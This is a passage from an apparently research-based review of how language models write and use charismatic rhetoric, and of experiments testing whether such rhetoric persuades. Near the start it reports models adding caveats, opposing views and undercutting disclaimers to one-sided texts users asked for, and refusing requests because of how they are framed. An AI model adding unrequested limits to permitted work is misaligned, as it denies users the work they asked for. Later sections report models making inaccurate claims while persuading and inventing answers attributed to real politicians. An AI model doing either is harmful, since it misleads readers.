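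The most likely explanation is that models react to how a request describes the text it asks for. The words "fallacy" and "propaganda" mark the text as objectionable, whereas "post" and "argument" do not. *DeflectBench* supports this explanation, because refusals by GPT-5.5 and Claude varied more with the framing of the request than with the content of the claim. A prompt for metaphors or ambitious goals contains no word that marks the text as objectionable, and Saeid and colleagues mention no refusals. If this explanation is right, refusals will do little to keep people from generating charismatic text for bad purposes.

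Models that comply with a request may still weaken the text they write. In the even-handedness test, the five models added caveats or opposing views in 27 to 42 per cent of cases where the user had asked for one side. In *DeflectBench*, roughly a quarter of Claude's outputs included disclaimers that undercut the argument. Anyone collecting examples of moral conviction would have to remove these additions.

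### How machine rhetoric differs from human rhetoric

Modzelewski and colleagues measured 196 linguistic features in 1,500 persuasive English passages and in the versions the models made from them. For each feature they calculated a paired Cohen's d:

d = average difference between machine and human version ÷ standard deviation of those differences

A d of 0 means no average shift, and a d of 1 means the average shift is as large as the typical spread of the differences, which is a big effect.

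Vocabulary changed the most. In GPT-4.1 Mini's open-ended texts, the share of different content words, such as nouns and main verbs, rose (d = 1.41). Machine versions generally contained fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", and repeated words less. Length can't explain the reduced repetition for three of the four approaches, because their texts were longer than the human originals and longer texts normally repeat more. The models also used more commas and dashes and fewer inverted sentences.

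The prompt changed the style further. Intensified versions contained more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "best". Subtle versions contained more uses of "might" and more plain statements. In open-ended writing, three of the four models used far more commands than people did. Modzelewski and colleagues didn't compare these shifts with those in neutral writing, so some of them may be general features of machine text, unrelated to persuasion.

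Most of these features describe grammar, so they reveal little about charismatic tactics. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) is more relevant because it counts classical rhetorical devices. Machine texts contained an average of 7.13 three-part lists per document, compared with 3.73 in texts by human experts. They contained 2.28 rhetorical questions, compared with 5.55 for experts and 5.11 for other people. Models may use three-part lists so freely because they fit almost any sentence, whereas a rhetorical question works only if the audience already knows the answer. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed.

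Readers now associate contrast with machines more than any other tactic. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) gives the example "We do not sell products. We build experiences." Epanorthosis is the Greek name for a figure of speech in which speakers correct themselves to say something stronger. The paper cites a large comparison of human and machine texts, which found that models trained to follow instructions differed more from humans in style than the base models they came from. The gap remained in larger models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines the same habit in research papers on language technology and notes that readers call it an annoying mark of machine writing.

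*Saying More Than They Know* seems to contradict this. It found slightly less correctio, the Latin name for much the same figure, in machine texts. The two works are probably counting different things, because revising a claim halfway through an argument differs from denying a claim that nobody made, as a slogan does when it denies selling products.

### Imitating presidents

Speechwriting allows a more direct comparison, because the human speeches are on record. In *How effective is OpenAI to write speeches for the US president?*, Savoy (2025) had GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4o (2024) write State of the Union addresses in the names of six presidents from Reagan to Biden. Each prompt named the president and the year, listed some topics and included the real address. The models produced ten versions of each speech.

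| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Presidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of six letters or more | 40.1% | 37.8% | 28.7% |
| "We", "us", "our" | 6.9% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| "I", "me", "my" | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Positive emotion words | 7.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Negative emotion words | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Achievement words, such as "win" and "plan" | 5.5% | 4.4% | 2.8% |

Roughly one word in twelve from GPT-4o was a form of "we", twice the presidents' rate. Third-person singular pronouns were almost absent, and "she" never occurred. It is hard to tell a story about a person without "he" or "she", so the models probably dropped storytelling, one of the nine tactics. Their frequent use of "we" and of words about achievement suggests that they relied on collective feeling and goals instead. However, Savoy counted words and did not code tactics, and the generated speeches were only about 500 to 650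 words long, a tenth the length of the real ones, which left less room for anecdotes.

To compare whole vocabularies, Savoy used a measure called intertextual distance. If A is the shorter of two texts, it is

D(A, B) = Σ |f_A − f_B × n_A ÷ n_B| ÷ (2 × n_A)

Here f_A and f_B are the number of times each text uses a given word, n_A and n_B are the lengths of the texts, and the sum runs over all words. Two texts that use the same words in the same proportions have a distance of 0, and two with no words in common have a distance of 1. The real addresses formed one cluster and each GPT version formed another. GPT-4o's Republican speeches grouped together, as did its Democratic ones, so its word choice reflected party to some extent. But its imitation of Reagan was closer to its imitation of Biden than to Reagan's real addresses.

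The speeches were also very alike. GPT-4o's versions of Reagan contained 1,221 different words in about 45,700, while the real Reagan used 3,384 in about 32,500. Some of this gap is expected, because ten versions of the same speech would overlap anyway and Savoy had set the models to choose fairly predictable words. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) found a similar gap with a setting that made word choice more random. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, each wrote 3,000 tweets in the style of Donald Trump. Trump's own 3,000 tweets contained about 5,000 different words, compared with about 600 to 1,400 for each model's imitations. The imitations covered only economics and healthcare, which may explain part of the difference.

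These results fit with the richer vocabulary that Modzelewski and colleagues found, because a model repeats little within a text but uses much the same words in the next one. Tactics can also follow templates. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that a single pattern of empathic tactics matched 83 to 90 per cent of the replies from six models. A reader may find nothing wrong with one such text, but thousands of them give a classifier far less varied training data than the number of sentences suggests.

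### Moral appeals and metaphors

Models also invoke some moral values more than others. Kao and colleagues counted words associated with five values in their generated attacks. In GPT-4's texts, 32 per cent of these words concerned care, 26 per cent each authority and loyalty, 12 per cent fairness and 4 per cent purity. Care was also the most common value in Gemma 2's texts, while loyalty was the most common in Llama 3.1's. The subject probably explains some of this, since attacks on defence agencies will mention protection and leadership whoever writes them. But a prompt that asks only for moral conviction may yield many sentences about protecting people and few about fairness, such as the mayor's complaint that the poorest streets take the water. Researchers who want both would do well to name the values in the prompt.

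For metaphor, there is an alternative to prompting. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, changed the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text, known as activations. They averaged the activations for metaphorical sentences and for literal ones, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote:

new activation = old activation + α × (metaphorical average − literal average)

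The factor α controls how strongly the method pushes a model towards metaphor. Li and colleagues tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024 by asking them to explain adjectives. With α at 5, between 26 and 52 per cent of literal explanations became metaphorical. One model had explained "icy" in "icy pavement" as extremely cold and slippery, but after the change it answered "extremely cold and unfriendly". "Unfriendly" makes little sense for a pavement, so a speechwriter would still have to find an image that suits the subject.

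## Testing whether charismatic text sways an audience

To test whether charismatic rhetoric works, researchers ask listeners how charismatic the speaker seemed, compare their opinions before and after the speech, or measure how much work they do or how much money they give. The same speech can do well on one measure and badly on another. The most careful experiments on the tactics themselves used a human speaker.

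### A speech for envelope stuffers

In November 2013, the Birmingham Children's Hospital in England needed about 30,000 letters for a Christmas fundraising campaign. For *Just Words?*, Antonakis and colleagues hired temporary workers through an agency to put the letters into envelopes at home. The workers did not know that the job was also an experiment. They came to the agency's office in groups of about eight, learned the task and collected enough material for 350 letters. Before they left, a professional actor gave a five-minute speech about why the work mattered.

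Antonakis and colleagues randomly assigned each session to one of three conditions. Some workers heard a standard speech and received a fixed £28.40, the minimum wage for three hours of work plus travel and instruction. Others heard a charismatic speech for the same pay. A third group heard the standard speech but also earned 12p for every envelope beyond the first 220. The researchers set this bonus just below the average cost of a letter in a trial run, so that they could compare charisma with about the highest rate that made business sense.

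| Condition | Workers | Average number of envelopes | Cost per envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speech, fixed pay | 35 | 230.9 | 12.3p |
| Charismatic speech, fixed pay | 41 | 271.2 | 10.5p |
| Standard speech, fixed pay plus bonus | 30 | 277.7 | 13.4p |

The charismatic speech raised output by about 17 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the bonus, and spot checks showed no loss of quality. For 30,000 letters, the saving would be about £540, so a charity would still save money overall if it spent less than that on improving the speech.

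The estimate is imprecise. The difference of 40 envelopes has a standard error of 19, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 78 envelopes, or from 1 to 34 per cent. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the speeches were equally effective, was 0.040. It rose to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, when Antonakis and colleagues allowed for possible influence between workers in the same session. Five workers dropped out, all from sessions with the standard speech, and counting their output as zero raises the estimated effect to 59 envelopes.

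Antonakis and colleagues kept moral conviction equally strong in both speeches, so at most eight of the nine verbal tactics differed between them. The delivery also differed, with coders counting about 150 fitting facial expressions and gestures in the charismatic speech and 25 in the standard one. A language model supplies only the words, so the 17 per cent figure can't be applied to machine-written text.

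It is also unclear how the speech worked. About 300 people recruited online each watched a video of one of the speeches. They rated the charismatic speech higher for charisma (5.4 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale), but its viewers did not consider the task more meaningful or report different emotions. Theories of charisma suggest that both should have happened.

### Contributing to a common pot

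Antonakis and colleagues then moved to the laboratory, where students in Lausanne played a game about cooperation. Each of four players receives 20 points per round and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot pays 0.4 points to each player, so player i earns

payoff_i = 20 − c_i + 0.4 × (c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)

where c_i is that player's contribution. A point in the pot brings the group 1.6 points but costs the contributor 0.6. If everybody contributes everything, each player earns 32 points instead of 20, yet each would earn still more by holding back while the others pay. Before the first of ten rounds, the players watched a video in which an actor urged them to contribute.

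| Experiment | Participants | Viewing | Contribution after standard speech | Contribution after charismatic speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic game | 436 | Alone | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11% (p = 0.35) |
| 2. Contributions also raise money for a children's hospital | 300 | Alone | 13.6 | 13.9 | 2% (p = 0.77) |
| 3. As in experiment 2 | 228 | In a group | 13.6 | 16.1 | 19% (p = 0.03) |

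Players in the first experiment who saw no speech contributed 7.9 points on average. This was significantly less than players contributed after the charismatic speech, but not significantly less than after the standard one.

Only the third experiment found a clear difference between the two speeches, which suggests that charisma works better on people who listen together, as the envelope stuffers did. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a direct comparison of the charisma effect in the second and third experiments gives a p-value of about 0.10, and the experiments took place months apart. In the first round of the third experiment, players contributed 16.7 points after the charismatic speech and 15.6 after the standard one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap widened later as contributions fell faster in the standard group, although the difference in the rate of decline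 was not statistically significant. Antonakis and colleagues suggest that the charismatic speech gave groups a shared identity that helped them keep cooperating.

If the social setting matters this much, charismatic text may have less effect on someone who reads it alone on a phone than on a crowd that hears it in a hall.

The first experiment, in Lausanne, also shows that an audience can notice charisma without acting on it, which is a reason not to rely on ratings of charisma. Its standard speech contained none of the tactics and its charismatic speech contained 20. Separate groups of students rated the two speeches 2.09 and 3.08 on a questionnaire with a scale from 0 to 4. Students in Birmingham rated the speeches used there 2.67 and 3.05. The charismatic speech in Birmingham raised output, while the one in Lausanne had no reliable effect on contributions, even though the gap in perceived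 charisma was more than twice as large there. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

### Weaker effects at a distance and in writing

Researchers compare effects on different outcomes with Cohen's d, which here is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For the envelope stuffers, d is about 0.48. *Computational Charisma*, by Schuller and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that found a similar average effect for charisma in person, 0.52, but only 0.21 overall. With a d of 0.52, about 70 per cent of people who experience the charismatic version score above the comparison group's average. With a d of 0.21 the figure is 58 per cent, and with no effect it would be 50. Similarly, Ernst's dissertation found that charisma improved performance face to face but not in a virtual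 setting.

Writing removes the speaker's voice and face as well. In a further experiment that *Just Words?* mentions only in a footnote and an appendix, Antonakis and colleagues asked students to write messages encouraging other players to contribute to a common pot. Some players received the messages as written, and others received them after the research team had added charismatic tactics. The added tactics had no effect on contributions.

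Of their experiments, this one most closely resembles asking a language model to make a draft more charismatic. It covers only one type of game, and the researchers may have rewritten the text clumsily, but it is a better guide to the effect of written tactics than a speech by a trained actor.

Other experiments with written messages have had mixed results. According to Antonakis and colleagues, Fest and colleagues found that a short charismatic text increased the effort of online workers. In the same paper, messages that expressed positive expectations or set specific goals did not improve performance, although they resemble two of the nine tactics, confidence and ambitious goals. Kvaløy and colleagues added motivational sentences to a data-entry job and found a benefit only when the workers also had financial incentives. Written encouragement can evidently work, but these results are not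 enough to predict whether a particular text will.

### Talks, tweets and governors

Studies of real audiences cover far more speakers than experiments can. Tur and colleagues studied 240 TED talks and found that talks with more verbal tactics attracted more views, and that a larger share of the viewers who rated these talks called them inspiring. Tweets with more tactics received more retweets.

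Tur and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for the TED result. They had 244 people rate photographs of the speakers for attractiveness, and they measured gestures, facial expressions and the pitch and loudness of voices. They also controlled for the topic, the age of the talk, the speaker's fame (measured by the length of their Wikipedia page) and whether the speaker wore red. The link between verbal tactics and views remained with these controls.

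But the speakers chose their own words, and someone who spends months on a talk may end up with both better metaphors and a better idea. TED also promotes the talks it expects to do well. Views are an odd measure of persuasion because people click on a talk before they hear its metaphors. The tactics can raise views only if people who have watched the talk recommend it. Retweets are a better measure in this respect, since people can read a tweet before sharing it, but they may share it to mock the author.

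Tur and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, in which people watched videos of speakers and judged them as leaders. They separated verbal from nonverbal charisma and found that only verbal charisma significantly predicted all the outcomes. Words may therefore matter more than delivery in how people judge a leader, although the speech experiments can't separate their effects.

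Jensen and colleagues make the boldest claim about real audiences. Their study of US governors linked more charismatic speeches to more people staying at home during the pandemic, and estimated that 5,350 lives were at stake. This estimate assumes that the speeches caused people to stay at home. But a governor who speaks with great conviction about the virus may also close schools sooner or govern people who were already worried. The estimate also assumes that we know how many deaths a given reduction in movement prevents, which depends on how far the virus has spread and what people do instead of going out. If the speeches caused only half of the apparent effect on movement, the number of lives would fall by roughly half too. The estimate shows that a small effect on each listener could matter in a large population, but it is much less certain than an outcome counted directly, such as the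 number of envelopes.

### Stories and moral appeals against facts

Researchers can use language models to compare rhetorical strategies on a much larger scale than they could with actors. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of people who did not have a persuasive conversation.

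Each model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to supply facts and evidence, to tell stories, to show that other people agreed, or to use devices from debates in the British Parliament. In "moral reframing" the model tied its position to the listener's moral values, and in "deep canvassing" it drew out the listener's views before arguing. The last instruction described all the strategies and let the model choose.

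Supplying information worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction, which told the model nothing about how to persuade. No other strategy, including storytelling, beat the basic instruction by more than 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the result to the number of fact-checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim, true or not, was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. Under the information instruction, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. But the errors do not seem to have helped, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information.

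These results count against the idea that moral appeals and stories are a language model's most persuasive tools, but they are only indirect evidence about charismatic tactics. Moral reframing means arguing from the listener's values, whereas a charismatic speaker expresses their own conviction. For example, a model using moral reframing might tell an audience that cares most about tradition that the mayor's flood barrier would preserve the old town. The mayor, expressing a conviction, says that it is wrong to let the poorest streets flood. The storytelling result is also indirect because the instruction asked for personal experiences, which a model does not have.

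The strategies also compete for space, because a model that writes three paragraphs about the woman in the attic has less room for the cost of the barrier and the number of houses at risk. The experiment therefore suggests that facts are a better use of a conversation than stories. It does not test whether adding a story to the same facts would make them more persuasive, which is the choice a speechwriter usually faces.

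Speeches also differ from these conversations in that the audience can't answer back. In two of the experiments, some people only read a 200-word message from a model. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 per cent more with GPT-4.5. The reported differences imply that the messages alone moved opinions by about 7 points, a substantial effect for a text that takes a minute to read.

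### Models against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, at persuading strangers in a text chat. The debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of such conversations, moved opinions by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI systems. These results are some evidence against verbal flair as the source of models' persuasiveness, since models relying on it should have had trouble against people who have trained for years to argue well.

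The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. To remove this advantage, the researchers made a model write replies of human length at human speed and compared it with debaters who had returned after about eight hours of coaching. The model lost its lead and was about as persuasive as the debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

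Hackenburg and colleagues also measured the language of conviction, the closest thing in the study to a charismatic style. They counted words that strengthen a statement, such as "completely", and words that soften it, such as "perhaps". The models used fewer of both than people did, and adjusting for these words did not reduce the models' advantage. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. This evidence is weaker than that from the 2025 experiments, which assigned strategies at random, because here the persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves.

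People in the chats were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The effects on opinion faded. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effects of vivid language might last longer, since images and stories are easier to remember, according to the theory of charismatic tactics. The speech experiments were too short to test this. Antonakis and colleagues collected the envelopes the next day and ran each game in a single session.

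### Getting people to give money

Participants give up nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, so a persuader who changes their opinions may still fail to get them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which a conversation's effect on attitudes was unrelated to its effect on behaviour, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action.

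They therefore ran a separate experiment with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after chatting with a professional canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the model increased it by 21.3p.

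The researchers had told the model to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. They tested no other strategy, so they can't say whether a moving story would have raised more. Participants rated the model higher than the canvassers on every persuasive quality in the questionnaire, from useful information to emotional effect. The ratings may be this uniform partly because people who have just given money look back favourably on the whole conversation. The effect was also short-lived, as neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

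Most appeals for money are one-way messages, and the gap between people and models is much smaller for these. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, half written by GPT-4.5 and half by people. Each participant could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it.

| Measure | Human writers | GPT-4.5 |
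|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus per post, writers trained in behavioural science | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Share of bonus per post, ordinary writers competing for a prize | 10.5% | 13.3% |
| Persuasiveness rating out of 7, trained writers | 4.84 | 5.09 |
| Persuasiveness rating out of 7, ordinary writers | 4.46 | 4.81 |

GPT-4.5's posts came out ahead in every comparison, but the differences in donations were less than a third of a cent per post. Each participant saw posts from both sources and had one small budget to divide, so the experiment shows that the model's posts attracted a larger share of the donations, but not that they made people more generous overall. How persuasive people found a post correlated only moderately with how much they gave (0.34 in the first study and 0.38 in the second).

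The model's posts used considerably more moral language than the human ones (d = 0.86 and 1.09), were more positive in tone, and had longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Moral language and positive tone are close to charismatic rhetoric, but Caffier and colleagues did not vary any of these features separately, so the results don't show whether either one led to the extra donations. They treat the analysis as descriptive and suggest that polished grammar might explain the advantage just as well.

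Some posts addressed a particular audience, such as young, religious women with left-wing views. People outside the intended audience rated GPT-4.5's targeted posts as less persuasive than its general ones. Posts written by humans showed no such drop. A model that tries to voice a group's feelings, as a charismatic speaker does, may therefore be less persuasive than one that doesn't try, if it misjudges its readers.

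### Answers that sound right

An audience may also admire a text without being persuaded by it. For *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) took questions from *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures answer the audience. They gave GPT-4 Turbo each question and the opening paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, and asked it to answer as that person in about 200 words. A representative sample of 948 British adults judged the panellists' real answers and GPT-4 Turbo's answers without knowing that a model had written any of them.

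Participants rated the invented answers as more authentic, relevant and coherent than the real ones. According to Haimerl (2026), who summarised the study for the University of Passau, more than half of the invented answers differed in content from what the panellist had actually said. A model could thus attribute false positions to a politician in answers that people find more authentic than the politician's own.

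The summary also describes the invented answers as "more convincing" on all three criteria, but the criteria were relevance, organisation and how typical the answer was of the speaker, none of which measures whether anybody changed their mind. The comparison favoured the model, because the panellists had spoken their answers live in a studio and participants judged them in writing. The study provides little evidence about charisma because Herbold and colleagues measured features such as sentence complexity and phrases like "I think" instead of charismatic tactics. They found that differences in style did not influence the judgements.

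### An experiment to isolate the tactics

None of these experiments with language models held the facts constant while adding or removing charismatic tactics. In a suitable experiment, one model would write two versions of a message from the same list of facts, one with the tactics and one without. Researchers would randomly assign readers to a version and then measure their opinions, effort or donations. Coders would have to confirm that only one version contained the tactics. The versions would also need to match in length and number of claims, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims strongly predicts persuasion.

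Keeping the facts constant between versions is hard. If the neutral version says that the flood barrier will cost £4 million, a model asked for a contrast might write, "We can spend £4 million on the barrier now, or spend it on repairs after the next flood." This adds the claim that repairs would cost the same, and that claim, rather than the contrast, might persuade a reader. A story also adds facts, so the fairest solution is to include the event in both versions. The neutral one can report that a resident of Mill Lane waited nine hours for rescue, and the charismatic one can tell it as a story.

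To learn which tactics matter, the researchers could decide separately for each tactic, by the toss of a coin, whether a text should include it. They could then estimate all nine effects together:

opinion after = b₀ + b₁T₁ + b₂T₂ + … + b₉T₉ + c × opinion before + error

Here T₁ is 1 if the text contains the first tactic, for example a metaphor, and 0 otherwise, and b₁ is the average change in opinion that the tactic produces. Each tactic appears in about half of the texts, so every reader contributes to all nine estimates. The model would have to write many texts on many subjects, because otherwise the result might depend on one unusually good metaphor.

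Such an experiment needs a lot of readers. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number required in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

if researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold. An effect as large as the one on the envelope stuffers (d = 0.48) requires about 70 people per group, which is more than Antonakis and colleagues had. The overall average of 0.21 requires about 360, and the effect of a single tactic in writing is probably smaller still. Online experiments can easily recruit that many people, so cost is not a serious obstacle.

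The same experiment could test why the tactics work if the researchers labeled the text as written by a model for half of the readers. The label should weaken the tactics if they work mainly by making the speaker seem competent, but not if they work mainly by making the message memorable. Evidence on such labels is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not make messages less persuasive, while Caffier and colleagues cite studies in which people valued advice and emotional support less when they knew it came from a model.

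## Building and checking a synthetic corpus

Saeid and colleagues built a synthetic corpus, a collection of model-written texts for training or testing, from ChatGPT's output. It contains 124,776 sentences, and their published figures are detailed enough to work out roughly what is in it.

### From prompts to 124,776 sentences

Once the researchers were satisfied with a prompt, they adapted it for ChatGPT's programming interface, which lets a program send requests automatically, and collected the sentences in batches. They checked the output by hand for the intended tactic, grammar and consistency with the prompt. Finally, they added material from the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, human-written texts in which linguists had marked every metaphor-related word.

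Saeid and colleagues briefly describe their checking as an "exhaustive manual examination of all tactics", which could mean that somebody read every sentence or looked at examples of every tactic. Reading all 124,776 sentences at five seconds each would take about 173 hours. Saeid and colleagues do not report how many people did the checking, how many sentences they rejected or whether two people ever judged the same sentence, and they give no measure of agreement such as kappa.

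The checks were also meant only to make sure that each sentence contained its target tactic. Someone checking for a contrast will notice if it is missing, but has no reason to record a metaphor in the same sentence.

It is also unclear how the researchers used the metaphor corpus. The linguists labelled words, but the classifier labels sentences, so the researchers needed a rule for converting word labels into sentence labels. If one metaphor-related word was enough, even a sentence saying that the council voted "on Tuesday" would count as metaphorical. The same label would then cover sentences containing ChatGPT's deliberate metaphors and sentences containing only ordinary prepositions.

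### Working back from the test set

Saeid and colleagues set aside 20 per cent of the corpus for testing and published the number of test sentences for each tactic. Multiplying each number by five gives an estimate for the whole corpus.

| Tactic | Test sentences | Estimate for whole corpus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor or simile | 6,710 | 33,550 | 26.9% |
| List or repetition | 5,778 | 28,890 | 23.2% |
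| Contrast | 3,291 | 16,455 | 13.2% |
| Rhetorical question | 2,431 | 12,155 | 9.7% |
| Sentiment of the collective | 2,116 | 10,580 | 8.5% |
| Moral conviction | 1,702 | 8,510 | 6.8% |
| Confidence that goals can be met | 1,597 | 7,985 | 6.4% |
| Story or anecdote | 802 | 4,010 | 3.2% |
| Ambitious goals | 529 | 2,645 | 2.1% |

The nine test counts add up to 24,956, which is 20% of 124,776, rounded up. Sentences with two labels would make the total higher than the number of sentences, and neutral sentences would make it lower. These effects could cancel out, but it is very unlikely that they would do so exactly. Almost certainly, then, each sentence has one label and the corpus has no neutral sentences.

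The reported scores point the same way. The classifier's accuracy equals its average recall weighted by the size of each class, and this must happen when every sentence has exactly one label:

weighted recall = Σ (n_k ÷ N) × (c_k ÷ n_k) = Σ c_k ÷ N = accuracy

Here n_k is the number of test sentences labelled with tactic k, c_k is the number of those the classifier got right, and N is the size of the test set. The two figures would normally differ if sentences had several labels. The data seem to be single-label, although the paper calls the task "multilabel".

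The counts also don't match the description of the corpus as having around 10,000 sentences per tactic. There were nearly 13 times as many metaphors as ambitious goals. If the split was random, chance could put the estimate for goals off by about 200 and the one for metaphors off by about 600, far too little to explain the gap. The added metaphor corpus may account for some of the extra metaphors, but not for the 28,890 lists or the shortage of goals. Saeid and colleagues write in their results section that the classes are unbalanced. The estimate for goals is close to what two full runs of their prompt, which asked for 1,232 sentences, would have produced.

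Counting the labels in the full data would settle the question. The paper links to a public repository called CharismaAI for the code and the other eight prompts, and lists a documented public release of the corpus as future work. For now, the test counts are better evidence than the round number because they come from the evaluation.

The lack of neutral sentences matters more than the imbalance. In the hospital experiment described in *Just Words?*, the standard speech contained 16 verbal tactics in 41 sentences, so at least 25 of its sentences, or 61 per cent, contained none. This synthetic corpus has no such sentences. If a classifier trained on it has to choose one of nine labels, it will assign a tactic even to "The council will vote on the flood barrier on Tuesday".

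### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

Suppose ChatGPT writes "By 2030, every bus in our fleet will run on electricity" and, a few batches later, "By 2032, every truck in our fleet will run on electricity". If the first sentence ends up in the training data and the second in the test data, the classifier can label the second using what it memorised from the first, so the test doesn't measure whether it can recognise a new goal.

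A random split makes this very likely. If a test sentence has k near-duplicates in the corpus and 80 per cent of sentences go into the training portion, the chance that at least one of the near-duplicates is there is

1 − 0.2^k

This is 80 per cent for one near-duplicate, 96 per cent for two and more than 99 per cent for three. Saeid and colleagues asked ChatGPT for varied sentences but do not mention removing near-duplicates.

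Experiments in other fields suggest how much such leakage can inflate a score. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) trained a model to find security flaws in computer code, then added part of the test set to the training data. Adding a fifth of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost in proportion as more was added. Leakage can also come from related items rather than exact copies. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) evaluated methods for detecting false statements by language models, using several questions about each scientist in a group. When questions about the same person could appear in both the training and test data, one method's score rose from 0.765 to 0.904, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another method's score rose only from 0.908 to 0.917. The two ways of splitting the data also used different averaging, so leakage may not explain all of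 the larger rise.

Sentences can also share an idea without sharing much wording. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and found that the answers formed two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that there are two groups. With 15 newer models, they found many rare images and one dominant one, which was again the river, in 604 of 750 answers.

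A random 80:20 split of those answers would put about 483 river metaphors in the training data and 121 in the test data. A classifier could score well on the test data by treating the word "river" as a sign of metaphor. It would then wrongly flag a mayor's literal statement, "The river rose four centimetres overnight," as a metaphor.

Repetition would probably be less of a problem with other subjects, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They also showed that the usual evidence for repetition is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 between two answers as a sign of convergence, but 20 to 32 per cent of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also scored above 0.8. The answers in Jiang and colleagues' study still did so two to three times as often, so some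 of the repetition is real.

Software can remove the most obvious near-duplicates. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) generated patent texts to train a classifier with 64 labels. They measured similarity by shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, and deleted a generated text if its similarity reached 0.95 with a real training text or 0.90 with another generated text.

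Those limits suit documents of a hundred words or more. The bus and truck sentences have nine of their eleven words in common, so their similarity is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82, when all words are weighted equally, and the filter would keep both. Giving rare words more weight lowers the similarity further, because "bus" and "truck" are rarer than "in" and "our". A stricter limit would catch the pair, but it would also delete sentences that are merely about the same subject.

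Keeping related sentences on the same side of the train-test split is safer. Yousefiramandi and Cooney kept patents for the same invention from appearing in both training and test data. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests AI tutors with many variants of the same trap, likewise assigned whole families of variants to either development or testing. A charisma researcher could train on goals for transport and schools and test on goals for hospitals, which would keep the bus and truck sentences on the same side.

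### Clues that give the label away

Besides opening dates, a classifier could mistake repeated phrases or punctuation for a tactic. If ChatGPT expresses confidence mostly with "I am confident" and "I have no doubt", the classifier may learn those phrases and miss confidence expressed in other ways, such as "This town has beaten worse rivers than this one". Three of the six examples in the published prompt for ambitious goals end in an exclamation mark. If ChatGPT copied this punctuation and the other prompts did not encourage it, the classifier could treat an exclamation mark as evidence of an ambitious goal.

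Whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a sentence can also hint at its label. The only human-written material that Saeid and colleagues mention is the metaphor corpus, and its sentences presumably carry the metaphor label. A classifier could therefore learn to label text as metaphorical when it doesn't sound like ChatGPT, and it would then find too many metaphors in a real governor's speech.

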